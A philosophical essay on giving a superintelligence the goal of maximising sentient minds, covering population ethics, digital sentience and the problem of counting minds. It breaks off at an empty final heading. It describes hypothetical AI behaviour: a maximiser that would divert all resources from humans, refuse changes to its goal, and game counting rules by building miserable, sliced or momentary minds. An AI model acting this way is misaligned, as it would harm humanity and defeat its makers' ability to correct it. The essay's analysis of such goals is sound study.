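# Maximising the Number of Sentient Minds as a Goal for a Superintelligence

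## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Maximising the number of sentient minds is a goal that a future superintelligence, an artificial intellect far more capable than any human, could receive from its makers or reach through its own moral reasoning. A superintelligence with this goal would use the matter and energy it controls to build computers and run as many minds as possible that can enjoy and suffer. At first it would control a few data centres, and later the Earth, the other planets and perhaps nearby stars. Farmland can hold solar panels instead of wheat, and the energy that heats a city can run a great many processors, so at some point the machine would have to choose between keeping people alive and running more minds.

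Whether it would be right to choose the minds depends on whether a new happy life makes the world better, and on whether anyone, human or machine, has a duty to bring about the best world available. Philosophers were debating both questions long before capable AI existed.

### Superintelligence and its goals

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skill and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could do only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because their members do not form a single intellect; a person cannot, for example, hold a conversation with the whole scientific community.

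This definition leaves open what a superintelligence's goals would be. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom (2012) later generalised the point in *The superintelligent will* as the orthogonality thesis, according to which, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal was to make happy minds could convert the Earth and space in the same way. Because happy minds look worth having, this case needs an argument that the paperclip case does not.

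Designers could write the goal in directly. They could also tell the machine to find out what is morally best and do it, which would be attractive if a superintelligence would reason about ethics better than people do, as Bostrom thinks it might. If the argument below is sound, that instruction would lead the machine to something close to the opening case. A mistake would also be hard to reverse, because an agent with a single goal has a reason to refuse any change that would make achieving that goal less likely. Bostrom concludes that a machine with a clearly identified top goal would generally keep it.

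### Sentience, welfare and digital minds

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In *The Edge of Sentience*, a review of the philosopher Jonathan Birch's book of the same name, Tague (2024) quotes Birch's shorter definition, the "capacity to have valenced experiences", where valence is the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience. A scalded dog feels pain, whereas a thermostat reacts to heat without feeling anything. Sentience is distinct from intelligence and may not require a complex mind. On Tague's account, the borderline Birch is looking for could fall among the fish and invertebrates. A machine instructed to maximise the number of sentient minds might therefore not need to make any as complex as a person's.

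Welfare is how well a life goes for the being that lives it. A composer who dies miserable may have given the world a great deal and still have had low welfare. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Some say pleasure, some say the satisfaction of preferences, and others list several goods, such as knowledge and friendship. *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves's survey of the field, treats welfare over a whole lifetime as a number on a scale where zero usually marks the threshold at which a life becomes worth living. A life above zero is worth living, a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and a life below zero is bad for the being that lives it.

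A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether one could be sentient. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, describe two main camps. Computational functionalists hold that consciousness arises wherever the right computations take place, while biological naturalists hold that it requires the right kind of biological system. On one version of the biological view, a chip could process information exactly as a brain does and still feel nothing. Klatzmann and Doerig object that no experiment could support this, because the chip's behaviour and reports would match those of the conscious brain. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that functionalists have not agreed how closely a machine must function like a brain before anyone may infer that it has experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025), in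 *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts. The experts' median estimate was a 90% chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, though the sample may contain too many people who already thought such minds likely or important.

The argument assumes that digital minds can be sentient. If they cannot, the machine in the opening case is replacing people with hardware that feels nothing, and there is no gain in welfare to justify it.

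### Better outcomes and what one ought to do

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, which is different from a theory of what one ought to do. Someone can believe that it is better for five patients to live and one to die than the reverse, and still hold that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give the organs to five others. Greaves mentions two ways philosophers loosen the link between the best outcome and the right act. Side constraints forbid certain acts even when they would have the best results. Prerogatives permit people to give extra weight to their own lives and projects, so a parent may pay for a daughter's music lessons with money that would do more good elsewhere.

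Greaves maintains that neither device can plausibly leave overall good with no role, and that any plausible ethical theory therefore includes an axiology. She notes some dissent. *Population ethics without axiology*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the usual practice of settling a theory of value before asking what else ethics contains. The order matters because a reader who agrees that one future is better than another can easily assume that somebody ought to produce it.

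Population ethics studies the moral questions that come up when an act affects how many beings will ever live, or which ones. Having a child is an everyday example, and climate policy is a larger one, since it may change how many people the Earth can support. On the total view, one population is better than another if it has more welfare in total, while the average view compares welfare per individual. In many other decisions the population size is the same whatever one does, so the two views rank the outcomes identically, because the average is the sum divided by a fixed number. When the population size varies, the two views can rank them differently.

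If one population has ten people with a welfare of 5 each and another has thirty people with a welfare of 2 each, the totals are 50 and 60 and the averages are 5 and 2. The total view therefore favours the thirty, while the average view favours the ten. Greaves and Ord conclude that, other things being equal, the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view and matters of relative indifference on the average view. The populations in such comparisons include everyone who ever lives, so people who have already died are counted whatever happens next.

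The same example shows that the total view's ranking depends on the zero point. Greaves observes that the view is not even well defined without one. Suppose the threshold for a life worth living is one unit higher than first thought, so that everyone's welfare is one unit lower. The totals are now 40 and 30, so the total view favours the ten. The averages fall to 4 and 1, so their order does not change. Anyone who claims on the total view that a universe of small digital lives would be better than a human one is therefore relying on a judgement about where a life starts to be worth living. A modest error in that judgement, multiplied by an enormous population, could reverse the ranking.

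### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for filling the world with digital minds takes five lines.

1. A new life worth living makes the world better.
2. These gains add up without limit.
3. It costs far less to make artificial minds with lives worth living than to sustain human beings.
4. One ought to bring about the best outcome.
5. So a superintelligence should devote all resources to such minds, even at humanity's expense.

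Premises 1 and 2 belong to axiology, and anyone who holds the total view accepts both. But a person could accept Premise 1 and reject Premise 2. They could agree that a new happy life improves the world, yet think that the trillionth such life adds less than the tenth did, or that all of them together can never add more than some fixed amount. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call an axiology additive if it allows the value of a world to be a sum of values that each being, or other bearer of value, contributes independently. The total view is additive and the average view is not. Premise 2 reflects the additive view that a new mind is worth no less because a great many others already exist.

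Premise 3 is a factual claim, or at least a forecast. Only premise 4 mentions duty, and the step from "better" to "ought" depends entirely on it. Someone who accepts the first three premises and also believes in a side constraint against killing can agree that the world of digital minds would be better but still hold that no machine may kill people to bring it about.

The word "all" in line 5 may look like exaggeration, but it follows from simple arithmetic. Let R be the stock of resources, h the welfare that one unit of resources yields when it supports humans, and d the welfare that it yields when it supports digital minds. If humans keep an amount x, total welfare is

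W = hx + d(R − x) = dR − (d − h)x.

If d is greater than h, every unit that humans keep lowers the total by d − h, so the total is highest when x is zero. A machine that maximised W would therefore leave humans nothing, whether the advantage was one per cent or a millionfold. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life is equally good for all of them, d is 120 times h.

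The formula treats h as constant, which favours the argument. But h should fall as x grows, because the first loaf of bread presumably does a hungry person more good than the hundredth. Even then, humans would get a share only if the first units did more good for them than for digital minds, and in a case like Shulman and Bostrom's those units would have to do a great deal more.

The argument has two conditions that are easy to miss. The first is that humans are not useful to the digital population. If they were, supporting them would raise d as well as h. Shulman and Bostrom make an exception for this case when they describe what follows from "a simple utilitarian perspective" once such minds exist, which is that all resources should go to them and humanity should perish if it is no longer useful. They present this as the implication of one moral theory and immediately turn to others that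 deny it. The second condition is that the new minds have good lives. If their lives are wretched, d is negative, and the same arithmetic is a reason to build none, however few resources they need.

Line 5 therefore supports maximising total welfare. The machine in the opening case was instead given the headcount goal, which is to maximise the number of sentient minds whatever their welfare. Adding a miserable mind raises the count but lowers the total welfare. Even if every mind were happy, the largest number of minds might not produce the most welfare, since, as Bostrom remarks, it could be more efficient to concentrate the computing power in a single super-intellect. So far the argument gives no reason to want a higher count for its own sake.

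Parts of this argument are older than the interest in AI. Shulman and Bostrom trace them to Robert Nozick's "utility monster" of 1974, an imaginary being that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, and to Derek Parfit's 1984 work on population size. Bostrom's early papers added superintelligence and the cheap copying of minds. He returned to the subject with Shulman, most recently in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), which lists tentative claims about how humans and digital minds might live together. In September 2026 the argument became a public quarrel over the beliefs of people who build AI, with AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which attacks the influence of utilitarians in AI companies. The essay uses "successionism" for the belief that artificial minds should take humanity's place. By early October, Émile Torres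 (2026) had objected in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term covers only some of the people who would be content to see the human species end.

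## The difference between counting minds and adding up welfare

Making more minds and making more welfare become different goals once resources are limited, because a machine then has to choose between many minds that each use few resources and fewer minds that each use more.

### Three goals

Take a population of N minds, and write w₁, w₂ and so on for the lifetime welfare of each. The machine's makers might give it any of these goals:

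- The headcount goal: make N as large as possible.
- The headcount goal with a floor: make N as large as possible, on condition that no life falls below zero.
- The total-welfare goal: make the sum w₁ + w₂ + … as large as possible.

A machine that pursues the headcount goal ranks a thousand minds in constant pain equal to a thousand contented ones, and above 999 contented ones. Making a mind happier usually takes energy that could have gone towards another mind. Since the machine gives no weight to happiness or misery, it will tend to produce miserable minds when resources are scarce.

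The floor excludes lives that are bad for those who live them. It still allows lives at zero, so a machine could achieve this goal in full without creating a single life worth living. The floor is also absolute, so if one mind in a trillion were bound to have a slightly bad life, and the machine could not tell in advance which one, it could not create any of them. Designers would also need to exempt the past, because some people who have died had lives below zero and the machine cannot change that.

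### A worked example

Suppose the machine has 10,000 units of resource and gives each mind r units, so it can make 10,000/r minds. Each mind's welfare is √r − 1, and a mind needs at least 0.25 units to be sentient.

The square root means that extra resources help a mind less and less. Going from 1 unit to 4 raises welfare by 1, and raising it by another 1 takes 5 more units. The −1 stands for a burden that every mind carries whatever its size, such as the needs that come with existing. A mind with less than one unit cannot make up for that burden, so its welfare is below zero.

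| Goal | Units per mind | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0.25 | 40,000 | −0.5 | −20,000 |
| Headcount with a floor | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 4 | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |

The headcount goal leads the machine to the smallest sentient mind, and the floor leads it to the smallest mind that breaks even. The last row takes a little algebra. Total welfare is

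W = (10,000/r)(√r − 1) = 10,000(1/√r − 1/r).

If u = 1/√r, total welfare is 10,000(u − u²), which is highest when u = 1/2, or r = 4. Welfare falls as r moves away from 4 in either direction. For example, minds of 2.25 units and minds of 9 units both give a total of about 2,222.

The headcount goal produces sixteen times as many minds as the total-welfare goal, but each of those minds has a life that is bad for it. With the floor in place, total welfare is zero, which on the total view is no better than an empty universe. On the average view, the best outcome is a single mind with all 10,000 units. On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a set level above zero, so the best outcome has fewer and better-off minds than on the total view.

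All the numbers here are invented, and the example assumes that minds are alike and that one scale can measure the welfare of all of them. The best value of r does not depend on the size of the stock, but it depends heavily on the burden. If the burden is k instead of 1, total welfare is highest when each mind gets 4k² units, which gives it a welfare of k. A smaller burden therefore favours smaller and more numerous minds. Once k falls to 0.25, the best size is 0.25 units, the smallest that can be sentient, and machines with the headcount goal and the total-welfare goal would build the same 40,000 minds. In this model, the headcount goal leads to less total welfare only if the burden is above 0.25.

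The result also depends on the square root. Suppose welfare is r² − 1 instead, so that it grows faster than resources. The headcount goal still yields 40,000 miserable minds, at about −0.94 each, and the floor still yields 10,000 at zero. But total welfare is now highest, at 99,999,999, when one mind gets everything. Even if welfare is simply r − 1, one mind with all the resources has 9,999, while two minds with half each have 9,998 between them, because the burden of 1 is subtracted for each mind.

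### The best size for a mind

A machine that maximises total welfare would choose the size of mind that yields the most welfare per unit of resource, and that size would determine how many minds it creates. Shulman and Bostrom consider sizes from an insect's mind, or even something like a thermostat, up to a superintelligence with more computing throughput than the whole human population. The greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. They add that, in the first case, insects may already have far more total capacity for welfare than humans do.

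An optimum at human size would need a threshold or a kink in the curve at about that point. Shulman and Bostrom think this coincidence is somewhat unlikely, though less so on theories that define well-being by reference to human experience or human nature. The worked example shows that the curve can peak somewhere in the middle, but a peak at the size of the human brain would be surprising, because natural selection shaped the brain for reproduction and not for turning energy into welfare. Even if the human brain were the ideal size, it would probably not have the ideal structure. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as people with perfect sight.

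Nobody has measured how welfare varies with the size of a mind, and it may not vary in any regular way. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse number with efficiency when they list fast copying among the ways digital minds could draw more welfare from resources. If digital minds outnumber humans, they may well have more total welfare, but it does not follow that they get more welfare from each unit of resources. The post also suggests that every mind capable of pleasure may have the same maximum intensity of pleasure. If so, and if welfare is pleasure, a larger mind might gain nothing from its size, and the minds that need the fewest resources would be best. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, however, that a larger mind could contain a greater amount of experience at maximum intensity.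 A commenter on the post raises the possibility that very simple minds feel pain only at full strength, because they have no means of weighing one interest against another.

### Whether a copy is another mind

Software makes minds harder to count, because the same program can run on two computers at once. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two streams of experience that feel the same, or support a single stream. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

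Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no pain to the world, and torturing a person is less wrong if an exact match for the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere and, if Unification is true, nobody can add any pain or pleasure to the world.

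He also argues that if every possible experience occurs somewhere, observations can be evidence only if identical experiences count separately. Suppose the cosmic background radiation in such a universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Observers who read 2.7 will far outnumber those who mistakenly read 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is evidence for the true figure. If identical experiences merged into one, each reading would occur about equally often, and an observer could learn nothing about the temperature from it.

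In 2008, a mailing-list contributor who signed as Bruno dismissed the ethical argument as "wishful thinking". The complaint is partly fair, since an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. It is weaker against the argument from evidence, because anyone who gives up on measurements also gives up the reasons to believe that the universe is infinite. The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom could find came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains exchanging matter piece by piece until they had swapped places. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, no matter which brain we say has moved.

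Bostrom and Shulman later restated the point as a proposition that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. That is enough for someone adding up welfare, since two equal streams of pleasure contain twice the pleasure of one, but someone counting minds also needs to know whether two identical streams belong to two persons or one. Bostrom deliberately leaves that question open, and Shulman and Bostrom remark that an exact copy may be a new person or only another instance of the old one.

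If Duplication is right, producing a second stream of experience may also take very few resources. Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wire. Someone draws an imaginary plane down the middle of every wire and component, slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, and then pulls the two halves apart. There is one stream at the start and two at the end. The second stream must begin when the insulation goes in, because drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing and the final step only moves apart two halves that already work independently. Once insulated, each half could respond to a different input without affecting the other.

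In this idealised machine the strength of the current makes no difference to the computation, so a maximiser could double its minds by slicing the wires, without using more copper or power, and then slice them again. In practice, wires that are too thin would start to make errors, and Bostrom thinks the number of minds could then be fractional. He considers a computer whose components follow their rules only with a certain probability, but all happen to follow them on one run. He finds it implausible that experience appears at an exact level of reliability, and prefers to say that such a computer might support 0.85 of a mind. Its experience would feel no fainter, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one subject feels it instead of two.

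### Minds within minds

Counting also becomes difficult when one mind is part of another. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, uses a thought experiment in which the people of China, linked by telephone, carry out the same functional processes as a brain. On a functionalist view, the country as a whole would then be conscious, and the citizens would remain conscious too. Counting the citizens and adding one may still give too low a total, because if the system would work as well without one particular citizen, China without that citizen also seems to count as a conscious mind, and so does China without some other citizen.

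Tomasik considers several rules for deciding which minds to count, and all have problems. Counting only the smallest minds leaves out the collective mind, even though its experience differs from any citizen's, while counting only the largest leaves out the citizens. Counting every subset of the matter in the universe would mean counting 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ subsets of 10⁸⁰ atoms, including one made up of half of one person's brain and half of the brain of somebody on the other side of the planet. Counting only connected systems would still include a person, the same person plus a cubic centimetre of air, and astronomically many more such combinations. He thinks it somewhat promising to specify the process behind each kind of experience and count the smallest systems that carry it out, but the list of processes might be almost as long as the list of subsets. For now, he picks out the systems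 that seem most distinct at each level, and he says he does not know the right answer.

The problem may arise in ordinary cases too. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* argues that if minds are wholly physical, it is hard to avoid the absurd result that many conscious subjects with almost the same experiences exist wherever we would count one. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt physicalism. Rethink Priorities' *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems* considers the narrower idea that brains contain hidden conscious parts. It concludes that few groups of neurons are likely to be related in the ways consciousness would require, and it recommends against acting on the idea for now. This is reassuring about brains, which were not designed to contain many subjects, but a superintelligence trying to maximise the number of minds would have a strong reason to design hardware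 whose parts were related in those ways.

There may be no true number of minds to count. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences had together, as when a person tastes cake while feeling the warmth of tea. They imagine an AI made up of a large system in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. The AI is plausibly one subject if these parts are densely enough connected, and 201 subjects if they are sparsely connected, or 200 if the orbiting system is not itself conscious. Connections could be added one at a time until the sparse case became the dense one, and it is hard to believe that any single connection would turn 201 subjects into one. They conclude that somewhere in between, the number is indeterminate or not whole, and that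 calling it 101 would wrongly suggest 101 ordinary individuals.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow one exception among the leading theories. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a mathematical measure of how far a system's parts work as a unit, always gives a whole number of minds. But it does so by drawing sharp lines, so a tiny change in structure can change the count enormously. Ordinary animals may raise the same difficulty. An octopus's arms act partly on their own, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether it has one subject or nine. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) discusses the challenge to the usual assumption that each animal has exactly one.

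### How small a mind can be

In the worked example, the threshold for sentience was 0.25 units, and the headcount result depended entirely on it. A lower threshold would mean more minds, each worse off. Existing theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply a very low threshold.

*Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) takes features that various theories associate with consciousness and looks for the smallest network that has each one. Two neurons that excite each other are enough for recurrent processing, in which signals loop back. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony. Seven can run a competition that settles into a stable winning state, and nine can score highly on Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman's measure of complexity. Requiring a large number of neurons does not help, because ten billion in a row, each connected only to its neighbours,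 seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

Herzog and his colleagues concluded that the theories are incomplete, not that pairs of neurons are conscious. They took the features in question to be at best necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. Bostrom and Shulman also acknowledge that many theories, read literally, imply that very simple systems are conscious to some degree, but they hold that any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. Sentience is also a stricter condition than consciousness, since a network might have an experience that feels neither good nor bad.

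A machine with the headcount goal has a reason to use the most permissive theory of consciousness its instructions allow. If two neurons in a loop were enough for a mind, a network of ten billion artificial neurons could be split into five billion minds. Even if each had only a trace of consciousness, as some theorists accept, it would raise the headcount by one, just as a person does, while adding at most a trace to the sum of welfare.

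### How a maximiser would exploit a counting rule

The machine's makers would have to settle these disputes and write down a rule. Whatever the rule, the machine would look for the way to satisfy it that used the fewest resources.

| What counts towards N | What the machine would build |
|---|---|
| Every running copy | One cheap mind, copied until the hardware is full |
| Only minds unlike any other | The same cheap mind, with one trivial memory changed in each copy |
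| Every conscious system, including parts of larger ones | Overlapping circuits, so that each component belongs to as many minds as possible |
| Only the largest conscious systems | Small minds cut off from one another, so that they never merge |
| Every separate bundle of experiences | Divided minds, with one subject for the taste of the cake and another for the warmth of the tea |
| Everyone who ever lives | Minds that last a moment before others replace them |
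| Everyone alive at the same time | Minds that share a processor and run extremely slowly |

Tomasik makes a similar point about the paperclip machine, which might pack small paperclips inside larger ones. Some of these designs could appear even without a goal of maximising the number of minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure alone could lead companies to delete outdated digital minds and replace them with newer ones, producing huge numbers of short lives. They also propose that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, which would make slow minds possible. If a million minds take turns on a processor that could run one at full speed, each lives through about half a minute of experience in a year.

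The makers could block each design by setting a minimum lifespan, speed and complexity. But they would choose those minimums by asking what makes a life worth having, which is the question they were trying to avoid by counting minds. After enough such repairs, they would have defined a good life and would be counting only the minds that met the definition.

Adding up welfare avoids only some of these problems. If Duplication is right, slicing a happy computer in two doubles the total welfare as well as the number of minds. Bostrom and Shulman also list several less familiar ways the amount of experience might vary, such as with how robustly a system carries out a computation. A machine maximising welfare would need to know how much each of these matters. But someone adding up welfare can count a pleasure once even if several overlapping subjects share it. Dividing a year of pleasure among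 a million minds also leaves the total unchanged, so there is no advantage in creating very short or very slow lives.

### The case for counting

A sensible person might still give a machine the headcount goal as a proxy for welfare. If every new mind has the same design and the same good life, total welfare is that life's welfare multiplied by N, so making more minds creates more welfare. In the worked example, as long as each mind gets 4 units, every additional mind adds exactly 1 to total welfare.

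Adding up welfare requires comparing the strength of one mind's pleasure with another's, and it is unclear how to do this for minds built in very different ways. Counting minds with a welfare floor also avoids this problem, because it requires only judging whether each life falls above or below zero. That might be good enough for a human government choosing among a few policies.

The proxy fails when the machine can choose the design. Giving each mind 0.25 units instead of 4 increases N sixteenfold, but total welfare falls from 2,500 to −20,000. Raising the floor would help. With a floor at 1, the machine builds 2,500 minds at 1 each, which is also the design that maximises total welfare. But the makers would have to know how welfare depends on resources to know that 1 was the right floor, and if they knew that, they could have given the machine the total-welfare goal directly.

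A defender of counting could instead say that it respects each subject. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, quotes John Rawls's famous complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Adding up welfare can seem to make this mistake, because one ecstatic mind can outweigh many modestly happy ones. A count gives every subject the same weight, however much or little it can enjoy. The textbook replies in *Separateness of Persons* that someone can value each painting in a collection separately, regret the loss of any one of them, and still think a sacrifice worth making to save others. In the same way, someone can care about each person and still add up their welfare.

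Maximising the number of minds is a poor way to respect them. Respecting someone includes caring how their life goes, but a machine with this goal would make a mind miserable, or delete it, whenever that made room for two more, and it would treat those two the same way.

A more moderate defender might value each mind's existence in addition to its welfare, so that a new mind contributes its welfare plus a bonus. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.5 makes 10,000 lives at zero welfare the best population. Any larger bonus favours lives below zero, and at 0.75 the best population is the same 40,000 minds at −0.5 that the plain headcount goal produced. The defender must then accept that those lives make the world better even though they are bad for every mind that lives them.

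## Why artificial minds could vastly outnumber humans

Premise 3 of the argument is that artificial minds with lives worth living require far fewer resources than human beings do. Any advantage for digital minds would be enough for the argument, because the formula in the first section would then allocate nothing to humans. But nobody can yet measure how many resources a digital mind would need, so a small estimated advantage could easily turn out to be a disadvantage.

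### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into welfare. A digital mind only as contented as an average person would qualify if it ran on a hundredth of the resources. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than a human. Philosophers dispute whether anything could have a higher status, but premise 3 does not depend on that possibility.

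The most straightforward route is a low cost of living. A digital mind needs hardware and electricity, but it can live in a virtual house, and it does not age or catch diseases. This route works on almost any theory of welfare because it lowers the price of whatever makes a life good. Premise 3 depends mostly on this route, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for offering little evidence for it beyond an allusion to the falling price of computer hardware. That trend does not show how much computation a mind needs.

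Digital minds could also run faster than human ones. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. On any theory where welfare builds up over the time a mind lives through rather than the time on the clock, this would amount to a thousand years of welfare. However, Shulman and Bostrom expect that, up to a point, a mind running twice as fast will need about twice the hardware, so a thousand years of experience would cost roughly the same whether a mind lived them quickly or slowly. A rich digital mind could still buy centuries of extra life, which no human can do. This matters on a person-affecting view, because the gain goes to someone who already exists.

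### One mind or many

Shulman and Bostrom list fast copying as the first route to large numbers of digital minds. Anyone with one digital mind and enough hardware could soon make a million copies, each an adult from the start. If copying continued until a new mind earned only what it cost to run, wages could fall below what a human needs to survive. Digital minds might then displace people even if no machine had the goal of maximising anything.

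The Forum post's objection that Shulman and Bostrom confuse number with efficiency applies here, though the post's author allows that the passage may just be in the wrong part of the paper. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin treat the number of digital minds and the welfare each can have as separate points.

The objection barely weakens premise 3, which concerns the total that a stock of resources yields. Copying also avoids the nearly two decades of food, care and schooling needed to raise a human to adulthood. But it matters morally whether the benefits go to one being or are spread across many. If one being gains more from a loaf than a hungry person would, its individual claim is stronger. If a thousand digital minds each gain a little from the same loaf, none has a stronger claim than the person, and their claims outweigh the person's only if we add them together. Someone who refuses to add up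 small benefits to different individuals could therefore favour the single being over the person but not the thousand minds.

### Routes that depend on what welfare is

If welfare is pleasure, designers could remove the limits that evolution put on it. Enjoyment of food fades as hunger does, and boredom dulls most other rewards. A digital mind could have lasting pleasures and little pain. Shulman and Bostrom add, more speculatively, that its pleasures might be more intense than any human's. Evolution had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it nearly as many. An engineer could make the two equally strong. This approach fails if every mind has the same maximum intensity of pleasure, as the Forum post suggests. The post also questions whether a mind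 that never tired of anything could function, since it might keep repeating one pleasure, though a hedonist could still call that an excellent life.

If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, designers could give digital minds preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. Many philosophers would exclude such a preference as unreasonable. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could want love, knowledge and friendship, as humans do, and find close equivalents in virtual reality with few resources. Preferences may not require consciousness, so on this theory a machine could increase total welfare by making minds that feel nothing. That would not fulfil the original proposal, which concerned sentient beings.

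Very strong preferences are a less convincing way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. In standard decision theory, an agent's choices determine its utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. An agent that assigns 0 to water, 1 to tea and 3 to coffee will make the same choices, even between gambles, as one that assigns them 0, 10 and 30, so their behaviour doesn't show that the second wants coffee more. One could rescale everyone's preferences to give each agent equal weight, but that would rule out super-beneficiaries based on preference strength and might count a thermostat as much as a person. Shulman and Bostrom think emotion and psychological complexity may help to measure the strength of preferences, but they do not show that digital minds would score higher on either.

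According to objective-list theories, welfare consists of several goods, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship and moral virtue. A digital mind might pursue an elaborate project for centuries without losing interest, or begin life with perfect motivation to do what is right. But if a good life needs a balance of goods, designing a mind to excel at one could leave it with too little of the others.

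Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. This is a persuasive reply to disagreement about what welfare is, since each popular theory has its own route. But if digital minds cannot have welfare at all, every route fails.

### Counting lives among the stars

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of how many minds could exist. It estimates how many potential lives are lost for every century that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

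| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | Astronomy, roughly rounded |
| Computing power per star | 10⁴² operations per second | A design nobody has built |
| Total computing power | 10⁵⁵ operations per second | 10¹³ × 10⁴² |
| Computing power per human-like mind | 10¹⁷ operations per second | An estimate of the brain's processing power |
| Minds running at once | 10³⁸ | 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ |

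If each mind lives for a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost per century of delay, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ per second. He assumes that simulating the minds' surroundings would take little extra computing power and that their lives would be worth living. Despite the size of this loss, Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small part of the possible lives, while a catastrophe could lose all of them.

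Bostrom takes his figure for a star's computing power, 10⁴² operations per second, directly from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury and gives no separate figure for energy. The Sun gives off roughly 10²⁶ watts, so a computer using all of that power would have to perform 10¹⁶ operations per joule. At that efficiency, a mind that needs 10¹⁷ operations per second would run on 10 watts. The human brain uses about 20 watts, so the estimate relies on hardware about twice as energy-efficient as a brain.

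Physics would allow much more energy-efficient hardware. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At Bostrom's rate, each operation uses about 30,000 times that much energy.

For readers who doubt that minds can be digital, Bostrom also gives a biological estimate of ten billion humans around each star, or 10²³ in the supercluster. The digital figure is a million billion times higher, but the comparison greatly exaggerates the energy advantage of digital minds. It gives them the whole output of each star, while the humans live much as they do on Earth, which catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light and wastes most of it on oceans and deserts. A human body uses about 100 watts of food energy. If a civilisation could turn starlight into food with little loss, a 10-watt digital mind would need roughly a tenth as much energy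 as a human, before counting housing and everything else people need. On the total view, this tenfold advantage is still enough for the argument.

### Two later estimates

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a much larger estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ possible human lives, in a passage reprinted online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. This is a total for the whole future, not a rate per century. It includes every star that probes could get to before the expansion of the universe puts it out of reach, perhaps 10²⁰ of them, and assumes that computers near Landauer's limit run for as long as the stars shine. These computers could perform about 10⁸⁵ operations, and a life of a hundred subjective years would take about 10²⁷.

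At the 2003 rate, ten billion years would yield 10⁴⁶ lives, a trillion times fewer. The extra stars account for a factor of about ten million of the difference, and more efficient computers account for most of the rest. Bostrom also assumes that no alien civilisation has already taken some of the stars.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, bases his estimate on energy rather than the brain's computing power. He assumes that digital minds would turn energy into consciousness about as efficiently as brains do, and that they would use one per cent of the available sunlight. On Earth alone, that would support 140 trillion digital people, compared with his figure of 11 billion humans. (The calculation uses 12 watts per brain, although he gives 20 in the text. Using 20 would reduce the total to about 85 trillion.) If digital minds filled every reachable galaxy until the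 last stars went out, there could be 10⁵⁴ lives.

Newberry also estimates that we should expect about 10³⁰ lives once we allow for the chance that humanity never gets so far. That estimate is the better guide to what will happen, but the larger figures are more relevant to what a superintelligence with this goal would try to achieve.

### Physics and guesswork

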